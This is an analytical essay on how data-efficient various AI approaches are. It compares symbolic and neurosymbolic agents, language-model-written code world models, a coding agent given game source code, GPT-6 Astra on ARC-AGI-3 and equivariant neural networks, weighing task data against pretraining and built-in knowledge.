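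This is a strong reply to the claim that networks inherently need hundreds of hours of play, but it doesn't show that they learn as fast as people. BBF's human-level result is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of its scores, so the agent can still do badly at particular games. The human scores come from players who had also practised for about two hours. Tsividis and colleagues point out that people play competently after a few minutes, so an agent can match a person's score after two hours and still be far behind after ten minutes.

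Progress on Atari may also fail to carry over to games like *Bait*. EfficientZero appeared a few months after EMPA, so Tsividis and colleagues could not test it. If its improvement over DQN on Atari carried over in full to their games, it would remove most of a thousandfold gap. But Rainbow, which learns faster than DDQN on Atari, did no better than DDQN on their games. Many of those games give no reward until the player has completed several steps in the right order, which makes exploration much harder.

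### Finding the objects in the pixels

AXIOM, a system from the company VERSES, starts from pixels, so it lacks EMPA's most obvious advantage. It contains no neural network and does not use gradient descent. In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) compared the system directly with BBF and with DreamerV3, a deep agent that learns a world model.

It consists of four *mixture models*, which explain data by sorting them into clusters. One groups pixels of similar colour and position into objects. Another groups objects of similar colour and shape into types. A third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left, which all objects share. The last predicts an object's next motion and the next reward from the object's type and position, the player's action and the nearest other object. In a game of bat and ball, for example, it can learn that a falling ball starts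 to rise when it nears the bat.

When a new observation arrives, AXIOM checks how well each existing cluster explains it. If one fits well enough, AXIOM adjusts that cluster by Bayesian updating. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. AXIOM can therefore add a bounce to its model after seeing it once, while gradient descent would usually need many small steps.

A model made of single events would not generalise, so every 500 frames AXIOM tries merging similar clusters. For example, if the player has lost points when the ball hit several different places along the bottom of the screen, merging these events lets AXIOM predict a loss anywhere along the bottom. Without merging, its score fell from 190 to 45 on the game *Gold* and from 206 to 48 on *Hunt*. AXIOM then plans by simulating hundreds of 32-step action sequences and favouring those it predicts will bring reward or new information.

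The table shows the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. Atari 100k allows ten times as many steps.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM with a preset contact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 |
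| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 |
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 |

Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM does at least as well as both networks on every game, but by their averages it does worse than both on *Drive* and *Cross*. It is clearly ahead on *Hunt*, *Gold*, *Fruits* and *Explode*. On *Impact* and *Bounce*, its lead is smaller than the variation between runs.

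The last column shows AXIOM's results when the researchers told it how close two objects must be to affect each other. This version beat both networks on all ten games. The distance is a single number, but someone has to tune it for each game. Without it, AXIOM must spend some of its 10,000 steps learning the distance, so the designer's knowledge directly replaces some of the experience AXIOM would otherwise need.

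Seeking new information can lower an agent's score, as it did for AXIOM on *Cross*, a game in which the player has to cross several lanes of traffic. AXIOM kept colliding with cars because it predicted that it would learn from the collisions. Without the incentive to seek information, it scored −7, the best result of any version, but only because it stopped trying to cross after a few collisions. A high score on this game is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to play it. EMPA is less prone to repeated collisions because it treats one collision of each kind as enough to learn from.

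The VERSES team created all ten games, with help from a language model. The games contain single-coloured shapes that follow smooth paths and seldom interact, which matches AXIOM's built-in assumptions. The team left most of BBF's published settings unchanged, although BBF's designers had chosen them for runs ten times as long. On *Hunt*, BBF took roughly 100,000 steps to reach the level AXIOM reached in 10,000, and DreamerV3 made no progress in 100,000. On *Gold*, both networks eventually learned but levelled off below AXIOM's score.

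Heins and colleagues also changed the shapes or colours of objects halfway through the games. New shapes had little effect on AXIOM. When the colours changed, it often treated familiar objects as new types, and its score dropped until it relearned how they behave. Because people can read its model, the researchers could tell it to ignore colour, which prevented the drop in some games. This did not help in *Hunt* or *Fruits*, where helpful and harmful objects have the same shape. The researchers have not yet applied AXIOM to Atari or Minecraft, and they say its main limitation is its hand-engineered priors.

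### Learning the shape of a mug

Object recognition is narrower than playing a game, but it allows a closer comparison because a designed system and a neural network can learn from the same views of an object. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) propose building AI from many copies of one learning unit, modelled on the *cortical columns* that repeat across the mammalian brain. Their first system is called Monty.

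Monty senses an object one small patch at a time, much as a person might explore it with a fingertip. At each stop it records the patch's location, colour, and surface direction and curvature. It stores these in a three-dimensional coordinate system attached to the object, in one step and without repeated training.

To recognise an object, Monty keeps a list of hypotheses about what the object is, which way it is turned and where on it the patch lies. Suppose the patch shows part of a curved wall, which could belong to a mug or a soup can. Each hypothesis predicts what Monty will find after its next move, and gains or loses support depending on how well the prediction matches. Monty can also choose a move that helps distinguish between the leading hypotheses, such as going to where the mug's handle should be.

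Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. After one view of each object, Monty correctly named about 50 per cent in new orientations, compared with 1.3 per cent for random guessing. After eight views of each, or 616 in all, it correctly named 88 per cent. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, learned much more slowly from random starting weights and reached about 30 per cent after one view.

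However, a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images learned the names from about as few views as Monty. Monty's design therefore replaced a great deal of pretraining data but did not reduce the task data any further. The network was worse than Monty at judging orientation, which its pretraining had not covered. Monty was also imprecise, with an average error of 46 degrees after eight views.

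Monty had a clearer advantage when it learned the objects one at a time. It remembered nearly all of the earlier ones, because adding points to its model of a spoon does not change its model of a mug. The pretrained network, which uses the same weights for every object, largely forgot the earlier ones.

Monty's designers gave it a good deal of help. Its simulated camera measures distance as well as colour. During learning, Monty received each object's name and exact orientation, so it could fit the views together. The network received the same labels but has no built-in coordinate system to put them in.

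Monty remains fairly accurate in some conditions it wasn't trained on. After training on 14 views of each object, it correctly named 98.6 per cent of objects in familiar orientations. New orientations and noisy measurements together lowered this to 88.1 per cent. When every surface was also the same bright blue, it still named 73.1 per cent correctly, because its designers gave shape more weight than colour. But every object was rigid and stood alone. Leadholm and colleagues have not yet tested objects that move or change shape, or tasks in which Monty has to act on the world.

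### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a neurosymbolic robot system with *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of blocks from one place to another, one at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

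With three blocks, the neurosymbolic system succeeded in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 34 per cent for the better of two VLAs. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had been trained on, the neurosymbolic system succeeded in 78 per cent of trials and both VLAs failed every time. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus takes this as evidence for combining neural networks for recognising patterns with symbolic methods for planning.

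The VLA's failure on four blocks is only limited evidence against it. The shortest solution takes seven moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If each move succeeds independently, a 34 per cent success rate over seven moves implies about 86 per cent per move, and only 10 per cent over 15 moves. So even a VLA that planned every move correctly would usually have failed. The same calculation predicts 90 per cent for the neurosymbolic system, somewhat more than the 78 per cent it achieved. Its result is good evidence that explicit rules carry over to a longer puzzle.

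The study is best known for reducing training time and energy use. SciTechDaily reports that the neurosymbolic system trained in 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for a standard VLA, and used 1 per cent of the energy. Duggan and colleagues conclude that explicit symbolic structure also improves data efficiency, but training time does not show how many examples a system used. The VLAs' figures cover only fine-tuning, the further training of an already pretrained model, so including the pretraining data would put them even further behind.

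The Tower of Hanoi is also close to an ideal case for a symbolic planner. Its rules are short and exact, and they stay the same however many blocks there are. A system that has these rules can plan a solution to the four-block puzzle without seeing any examples of it. Writing such rules for folding a shirt would be much harder, because there is no short list of possible states and legal moves.

*NS-VLA* (2026) offers some evidence from a wider range of tasks. It adds a symbolic level to a VLA to choose the next basic step, while a neural network produces the movements. On a set of long simulated tasks, this system completed 57.9 per cent after finishing the first step, compared with 40.9 per cent for general-purpose VLAs. This advantage is much smaller than the one on the Tower of Hanoi.

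The difference was larger when the robot had to learn by trial and error, with a reward only for finishing the whole task. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced no successes in 640 attempts, so the network had no reward to learn from. A training method that used the division into steps produced 195 successes.

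## When a language model writes the program, whose data efficiency is it?

EMPA could search only among rules expressible in the small language its designers had written. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of code, so it can propose rules in an ordinary programming language such as Python. Researchers call the resulting program a *code world model*. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how the language model writes the code, which then simulates the world.

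Systems of this kind learn some games from very little play. But the language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text, so it is harder than with EMPA to tell where the data efficiency comes from.

### Propose, test, repair, plan

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal on a grid. It takes a few random steps and records each one as a state, an action and the state that followed. A language model reads some of these records and writes a function that moves the player one square in the chosen direction. The system then runs the function on every record. The function gets one wrong, because the player tried to walk into a wall and stayed put. The system sends this failure back to the language model, which adds a test for walls:

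```
def next_position(player, action, walls):
    target = player + STEP[action]
    if target in walls:       # added after the failed prediction
        return player
    return target
```

The new version fits every record. A planner, an ordinary search procedure, now uses the function to simulate sequences of moves and picks one that reaches the goal. If something unexpected happens along the way, the system adds it to the records and repairs the function again.

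One failure was enough because the language model had already learned about walls in pretraining. Suppose that, before seeing any records, the model would write the right program once in about 1,000 attempts, which gives the program a prior probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰. With error and risk both at 5 per cent, the earlier formula gives about 200 examples as enough, compared with 1,450 for a program that takes 100 bits in a hand-written language. The 200 examples don't include the pretraining data from which the model learned this prior.

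A language model could also predict each next state itself, without writing a program. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the written rules of three small simulated worlds. The programs it wrote predicted all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly. When the model predicted the states one by one, it got none of the 24 sequences right.

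Small errors accumulate in step-by-step prediction. A predictor that is right 95 per cent of the time gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. In one of the worlds, a planner using the program scored 7.5, as high as a planner using the true rules. With the model's own predictions it scored 0, less than the 3.8 from random actions. Some of those predictions, however, may have been in a format the software couldn't read.

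### WorldCoder

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) builds the loop around GPT-4 and tests it on grid games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder takes at least ten actions before it writes its first program. The program must reproduce every recorded step and imply that the agent can reach a reward.

The requirement that a reward be reachable matters most before the agent has received one. Suppose the agent must open a door with a key it hasn't found yet. The language model has to guess at a reward the agent could reach, such as one for touching the key. The agent then goes to touch the key and, even if it gets no reward, ends up next to it. Tang and colleagues report that this optimism about rewards can reduce the number of actions needed to find one by orders of magnitude.

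Long programs need many repairs, so WorldCoder has to choose which draft to repair next. It estimates each draft's chance of a successful repair from the share of records the draft explains, and lowers the estimate after each failure. A draft that explains 60 per cent of the records starts at 0.57, and one that explains 50 per cent starts at 0.50. After two failed repairs, the first draft's estimate drops to 0.44, and WorldCoder becomes more likely to try the second. With this method, GPT-4 could write programs of more than 150 lines.

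A deep reinforcement-learning agent needed more than a million steps to learn two-box Sokoban. Tang and colleagues describe WorldCoder as dramatically more sample-efficient and say it can transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing its code.

Tang and colleagues also tested ReAct, in which the language model reasons in words and picks each action itself. ReAct had the same knowledge of Sokoban from pretraining but could not play it effectively. This is good evidence that writing, testing and planning with a program contributes something beyond GPT-4's knowledge. It doesn't show that this process would work without that knowledge, and the researchers list strong priors as one of the differences between WorldCoder and deep reinforcement learning.

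### Many small programs

A single program becomes harder to write as the number of rules grows. Schwoebel and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model written rules for a series of invented worlds. With four interacting rules, its programs were right on every test case. Their accuracy fell to 53 per cent with eight rules, 25 per cent with 12 and 15 per cent with 16. Since the model was given the rules, it failed at turning them into code. The test used only three programs for each number of rules, and the model is small by current standards, so larger models may not share a limit of about eight rules.

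*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by having a language model write hundreds of small programs. Each covers a single regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". To predict what happens next, PoE-World raises each program's probabilities to the power of that program's weight and multiplies the results.

Suppose the player presses left while standing against a wall. A program about movement gives moving left a probability of 0.9 and staying put 0.1. A program about walls gives moving left 0.1 and staying put 0.9. If their weights, used as exponents, are 1 and 2, moving left scores 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and staying put scores 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. Scaling the scores to sum to 1 gives staying put a probability of 0.9. A program that does not cover movement gives both outcomes equal probability, so it does not affect the result. A gradient-based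 method sets the weights to make the recorded play as probable as possible, and PoE-World deletes programs with very low weights.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. For each game, PoE-World received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, then played at most 3,000 steps itself. The Montezuma's Revenge demonstration earned no points. They also made new versions of both games that rearranged familiar objects, and gave no demonstrations of these. PPO, in the table below, is a standard deep reinforcement-learning method. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and an agent scores in Montezuma's Revenge only if it collects a key.

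| Agent | Pong | Pong with three balls | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |

The result on Montezuma's Revenge is impressive because PPO never collected the key in 20 million steps, but PoE-World was not reliable. In a separate count, its plans succeeded in five of nine attempts on the original game and four of nine on the rearranged one. PoE-World still lost badly at Pong, and PPO overtook it after a little over a million steps. PPO is also a weak baseline when data are scarce. EfficientZero and BBF, which learn Atari games from 100,000 steps, would have been a harder test on Pong.

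PoE-World had help that PPO lacked. Besides the demonstrations, it received a list of objects from a detector. The researchers had to patch this detector by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games. The language model had probably also learned in pretraining what keys, ladders and skulls usually do in games. It is unlikely to have memorised a solution to the rearranged levels, but this general knowledge would still apply to them.

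The comparison with WorldCoder is more even, since both systems used a language model and the same demonstrations. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000. WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that do not exist in the game. PoE-World could delete such mistakes one at a time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues conclude that splitting the model into parts was critical. They point out that splitting a model is a different choice from writing it as code, because a neural network can also have separate parts.

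*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) limits the data further. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of Crafter, a survival game with zombies, crafting and random events, and receives no rewards or goals. Each of OneLife's rules has a condition and an effect. For example, a rule about zombies applies only when there is a zombie, and gives probabilities for where the zombie will move. OneLife predicts using only the rules whose conditions hold, so it doesn't adjust a rule about the player's inventory when a zombie moves.

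OneLife beat a strong baseline at identifying the true next state in 16 of 23 scenarios. Khan and colleagues compared it with several systems, including PoE-World, so the result mainly shows progress in learning programs. They also had to rebuild Crafter to supply a complete description of the game in structured text, so OneLife, like EMPA, did not have to find the objects in an image.

PoE-World and OneLife both had the language model write ordinary Python because it was much worse at specialised languages for probabilities. They suggest that this is because Python is far more common in its training data. Designers of domain-specific languages try to make the right program short, but PoE-World and OneLife needed it to resemble code that the language model had already seen. Much of their data efficiency therefore depends on the pretraining data.

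### Being told the rules or finding them out

Schwoebel and colleagues measured how much of the saving came from the written rules. One of their worlds simulates a software project that accumulates debt and bugs, where the number of new bugs is the debt divided by four, rounded down. Given the rules and no observations, the language model wrote a program that was right on every test case. Its program was right on 43 per cent when it had only records of 1,000 random actions.

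A small neural network trained on the same records got 40 per cent, so with equal information the program was hardly better. When the test used numbers ten times larger than those in the records, the program still got 43 per cent, while the network got nothing right. In this world, the written rules accounted for most of the apparent data efficiency, and code helped mainly by extrapolating.

Larger language models did no better with the same records. One with 30 billion parameters got 33 per cent, and a reasoning model with 20 billion got 43 per cent. The records did not contain enough information, because dividing by four and dividing by five both round down to zero until the debt reaches four, and random play seldom builds up much debt.

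Choosing actions more carefully did help. In a further experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues supplied 108 candidate rules and picked the actions that would best distinguish between them. This method identified the right rule after 11.2 steps on average, while random play never identified it in two of the five cases. EMPA similarly gained much of its efficiency by looking for collisions it had not yet seen.

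### An agent that reads the source code

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) supplied far more knowledge in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*. They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the complete source code of each game. The agent wrote a program that chooses the player's actions directly, with no separate planner. It could test and revise this program over up to 1,600 episodes, but the finished program received only the same observations as the deep-learning agents.

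The researchers set a target for each of 16 tasks and counted the steps needed to reach it. For MiniGrid and StarCraft the target was an 80 per cent success rate. For the other games it was the lowest final score from three runs of a standard deep reinforcement-learning method. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Standard deep agent | Deep agent with a learned world model | Coding agent with source code |
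|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid DoorKey (find a key, unlock a door, reach a goal) | Not reached | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| MiniGrid Memory (remember an object seen earlier) | Not reached | Not reached | 1,221 |
| StarCraft, three units against five | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
| Spread, three cooperating agents | 2,900,000 | 166,667 | 2,500 |
| LunarLander without wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
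| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

On DoorKey, the coding agent needed less than 1/220 of the steps that DreamerV3 did. But very little of the agent's play may have been learning, whereas DreamerV3 had to discover the rules by playing. The agent's step counts include the 100 episodes it plays to confirm that a program has reached the target. An episode of Spread lasts 25 steps, so 100 of them take 2,500, which is the total in the table. So the agent's first program apparently passed in all three runs, before the agent had learned anything from playing. The 1,789 steps on DoorKey come to about 18 per confirming episode, so they were probably mostly confirmation too.

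The ratio also depends on the target. Schwoebel and colleagues, using a different set-up, report that DreamerV3 first solved DoorKey after 9,640 interactions, but a first success is a much easier target than an 80 per cent success rate.

On BipedalWalker the coding agent used only 16 per cent less data than PPO, and DreamerV3 eventually walked better. The source code contains the robot's physics but not the settings that keep it upright, so the agent had to find those by trial and error. After the robot fell, for example, the agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 so that the robot would switch legs earlier.

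The same weakness appeared when the agent had only recordings to learn from and could not play at all. Here are its average scores beside those of the best learning method for each group of tasks:

| Recorded tasks | Best learning method | Coding agent with source code |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through mazes | 62.0 | 176.9 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Kitchen jobs with a robot arm | 54.4 | 90.2 |
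| MuJoCo locomotion (simulated running, hopping and walking) | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 34.8 | 17.4 |

On one walking task, the agent chose a program because the program imitated successful recorded actions more closely. In the final test, that program moved the robot backwards in at least 67 of 100 episodes. The agent also had no clear advantage when recordings were scarce. With ten recordings of a running robot, it scored 41.0 and a deep-learning method called CQL scored 40.9. With all 1,000 recordings, the agent scored 42.7 and CQL scored 49.1.

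Source code replaced data completely on BabyAI, a set of tasks in which the player follows written instructions on a grid. The agent solved all six tasks every time without demonstrations. The best deep-learning method averaged 65 per cent after 2,000 demonstrations of each task.

### The same agent without the source code

Zhang and colleagues reran the agent on the 16 games without giving it the source code. It still had a description of the task, documentation of the controls and the results of its own play. It scored higher with the code on eight games, higher without it on three, and the same on five. On all four MiniGrid games, including DoorKey, the agent succeeded every time with and without the code. The largest difference was on BipedalWalker, where it averaged 296 with the code and 236 without.

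So the agent didn't need the source code for most of these games as long as it could play them. It needed the code much more in the kitchen, where it had only recordings. One set of recordings contained few examples of the robot arm finishing all four jobs. Programs written with access to the source code finished all four in 92 per cent of episodes, compared with 3 per cent for those written without it. The code defines when each job counts as done, so the agent could work out which recorded movements belonged to which job.

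This comparison isolates the knowledge in the supplied code, but it does not separate what the agent learned during play from what its language model learned in pretraining. MiniGrid, StarCraft and LunarLander are well-known public environments, and GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included their code or discussions of how to solve them. Zhang and colleagues did not test the agent on newly invented games. They also give no step counts for the runs without source code, so how much play the code saved is unknown. On MiniGrid, these runs cost less, $0.47 per game instead of $0.91, which suggests that the agent didn't struggle without the code.

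Source code was also useful when a game changed. The MiniGrid programs were written for a view of seven by seven squares and succeeded in at most 1 per cent of episodes with a view of five by five. The agent then read the code and revised it once, without playing, and the programs succeeded in at least 98 per cent. Larger changes were harder. The agent also revised a StarCraft program written for eight units against nine. The version for ten against eleven won 94 per cent of games, but the version for 27 against 30 won none.

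### ARC-AGI-3: new games without instructions

A fairer test would use games that the model cannot have read about. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, comes closer to this. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1 per cent on it.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with another that retained more information. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

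With retained reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting, including "none". With notes alone, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. This suggests that it usually failed in the standard harness because it lost useful information, not because it couldn't work out the rules.

ARC Prize also compared GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96 per cent of levels, the model with retained reasoning used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI on this measure. Actions are the task data in these games, so by this measure the model now learns them from less data than a typical person does. However, the games are deterministic and each has a definite goal, so the result may not carry over to messier environments.

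The model's notes look much like what a designer of symbolic systems would write. The model listed objects, coordinates and rules, and made up a compact notation for each game. In one game with movable coloured parts, it wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

In another harness, PRO-LONG, the model could also run code. For a maze game it wrote a route finder, then added a program for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a script that checked its predictions against what it observed. This is close to WorldCoder's loop, except that the model put it together itself.

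Tools that people build for these games have been less flexible. One hand-crafted harness scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The research group Tufa Labs has said that hand-made tools hurt performance. A designer who has studied one game can easily build in assumptions that are false in the next, while a model that writes its own tools can start again for each game.

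The games were new to GPT-6 Astra, but it may have been trained on similar ones. The Decoder raised this possibility for Anthropic's models, and ARC Prize does not report what OpenAI used for training. Such training can help. Schwoebel and colleagues trained a language model on 128 small puzzles about lists of numbers, and it then solved 40 per cent of 60 puzzles it had not seen. When they scrambled the answers in the training puzzles, the model solved only 6 per cent.

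In another of their experiments, models practised medical diagnosis in 60 simulated specialties and took a test on 20 others. The smallest model improved from 37 to 66 per cent, but the largest improved only from 78 to 81 per cent, which could be chance. Practice on unrelated worlds did not help. These results make it plausible that practice on similar games contributed to the rise on ARC-AGI-3, but they are not evidence that OpenAI used such games. If it did, the pretraining data includes those games, and the action counts measure only the last stage of learning.

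### Who gets the credit, and what is the bill?

Supporters of symbolic AI can fairly claim some credit for these results. Language models that picked actions directly did badly at Sokoban and Montezuma's Revenge, and did much better when they wrote explicit rules for a planner to use. The programs also worked on larger numbers and rearranged levels. Even when GPT-6 Astra could choose its own methods, it wrote symbols and rules and built search procedures.

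But a neural network trained by gradient descent wrote all of these programs. People supplied EMPA's language of rules, exploration strategy and planner, whereas GPT-6 Astra supplied all three itself on ARC-AGI-3. It also got its best score using hidden reasoning that ARC Prize could not inspect, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that reasoning resembled the symbolic notes. Explicit programs seem to be a good way to store and use knowledge about a new environment, but deep learning now does much of the designer's work of proposing them.

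The table shows what each system used besides its experience of the game.

| System | Task data | Pretraining | Knowledge that people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA | Usually under 1,000 steps for a person; EMPA needs a similar number | None | A language of rules, object lists, exploration and planning methods |
| PoE-World | Under 1,000 demonstration frames and at most 3,000 steps | A language model | A planner and an object detector patched for each game |
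| OneLife | One episode | A language model | A rebuilt game that describes its own state |
| Coding agent on DoorKey | 1,789 steps, probably mostly confirmation | GPT-6 Astra | The game's source code |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels | GPT-6 Astra | A general-purpose harness |

Pretraining uses far more data than anything else in the table. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, trained on 33 trillion tokens. On DoorKey, the coding agent needed about 398,000 fewer steps than DreamerV3. If we count a token as equal to a step, a model pretrained on as much data as DeepSeek's would have to save that many steps on each of about 83 million tasks to offset its pretraining.

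Text is cheap to collect and a robot's movements are expensive, so tokens and steps are not really equal. A robotics laboratory that can rent an existing model can reasonably count only task data, because someone else has already paid for the pretraining. Anyone who wants to know whether the learning method itself is efficient has to count the pretraining data as well as the task data. When both are counted, EMPA is still far more data-efficient than any of the systems built on language models, but only in games that its hand-written language can describe.

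## Does building structure into a neural network save data, and does the saving last?

EMPA's designers put their knowledge into a language of rules. Designers can also put knowledge into a neural network, either by building it into the network's calculations or by training the network on invented data before training it on real examples. The network stays flexible, and researchers can measure how the saving in data changes as the training set grows.

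### Three ways to change a learning curve

On many tasks, a network's error falls with the number of training examples *D* roughly as

error ≈ *E* + *A* × *D*^(−β).

*E* is the error that remains even with unlimited data. *A* sets how far above *E* the curve starts, and β sets how steeply it falls. Built-in structure can change any of the three.

In an illustrative example, a plain network has *E* = 0, *A* = 1 and β = 0.3, and adding structure halves *A*. The structured network then reaches any given error with about a tenth of the data, because 2^(1/0.3) is about 10. The ratio is the same at a thousand examples as at a billion, so this saving lasts.

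But if the structure is slightly wrong, it may also add a floor of 0.01:

| Examples | Error of the plain network | Error of the structured network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.073 |
| 460,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100 million | 0.004 | 0.012 |

The plain network overtakes at about 460,000 examples, and from then on the structure does harm.

Structure that makes the curve steeper saves more data as the target error gets lower. If β rises from 0.3 to 0.6, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 46 examples instead of 2,150, and reaching 0.01 takes 2,150 instead of 4.6 million. According to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, most researchers assume that a network's design does not make the curve steeper and changes the error only by a constant factor.

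### Networks with rotation built in

Symmetry is a good test case because the built-in knowledge can be exactly right. If we rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and its energy stays the same. An ordinary network has to learn this from molecules in many orientations. An *equivariant* network satisfies *f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*) for every rotation *g* and input *x* before any training, so rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the output.

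*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduces such a network, NequIP, which predicts energies and forces for simulations of molecules and materials. Each training example requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation, so needing fewer examples saves a lot of computing time. NequIP describes each atom with plain numbers, arrows and more complicated geometric objects. When neighbouring atoms exchange information, the network multiplies a learned function of their distance by a fixed function of their direction. Training can change the function of distance but not the function of direction, so the arrows turn with the molecule whatever the network learns.

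Batzner and colleagues trained NequIP on 133 structures of water and ice, whereas an earlier network, DeepMD, had used 133,500. When the training favoured forces, NequIP's force errors were less than half of DeepMD's on liquid water and on all three sets of ice structures, but its energy errors were larger. When the training gave energies more weight, its force errors rose above DeepMD's on three of the four sets. So the thousandfold saving applies to forces but not to energies. A structure of 100 atoms also supplies 301 numbers to learn from, three force components for each atom and one energy, so 133 structures contain more data than they may seem to.

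NequIP and DeepMD differ in many ways, so Batzner and colleagues also compared NequIP with a version that used only plain numbers. With 1,000 training structures of aspirin, adding arrows reduced the force error by 69 per cent, and adding the more complicated objects brought the reduction to 80 per cent. They also trained both versions on 10 to 1,000 structures of water. The arrows made the learning curve steeper, which surprised the researchers because different methods usually have about the same slope on a given data set.

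The version without arrows uses only the distances between atoms, so it already gives the same energy for a rotated molecule. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of tracking directions in a way that respects the symmetry, but gives little evidence about a network with no symmetry at all.

### Does the advantage survive more data?

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did include a network without built-in rotational symmetry, and they trained on as many as 34 million examples. They fitted a learning curve to each of four designs and found an error floor of about zero for all of them. The last column of the table is calculated from β.

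| Network | How it handles geometry | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no built-in rotation | 0.31 | 9.4 times as much |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 5.9 times as much |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4 times as much |
| eSEN | More complicated geometric objects | 0.75 | 2.5 times as much |

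In these results, the advantage of structure grows with the amount of data. It also grew with computation, even when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in actual training hours, which puts equivariant networks at a disadvantage because they use graphics processors less efficiently. But the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC has no arrows and still improves faster than EGNN, probably because it combines information from more atoms at once. Some of the gain must therefore come from a richer description of the molecule.

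Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, training both to predict how solid objects move and collide. They kept computation fixed and varied the amount of distinct training data from about 2 million to 200 billion tokens, where each token is one face of an object's surface. The equivariant transformer was better throughout, and its advantage was largest when data were scarce.

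The researchers then gave the ordinary transformer randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of its examples. When it trained on small data sets for thousands of passes, it became as data-efficient as the equivariant transformer. Adding altered copies of the examples also helped networks on Omniglot and the ARC puzzles.

Brehmer and colleagues also found that the equivariant transformer made better use of computation, and training on altered copies didn't remove this advantage. With practically unlimited data, its error was about half the ordinary transformer's at every computing budget they tried, over a thousandfold range. Going by its fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The two models' errors fell at about the same rate as computation grew, so here structure changed *A* but not the slope. However, these budgets count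 theoretical operations, and the real training times of two models with the same count could differ by a factor of ten.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reached a less favourable conclusion about altered copies. When they trained on 1 per cent of their data for 100 passes, rotated copies stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting, but eSEN's lead kept growing. The tasks and networks are too different to say which result is more typical. Brehmer and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of symmetry better, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's shows how large an advantage a good combination of design choices can give.

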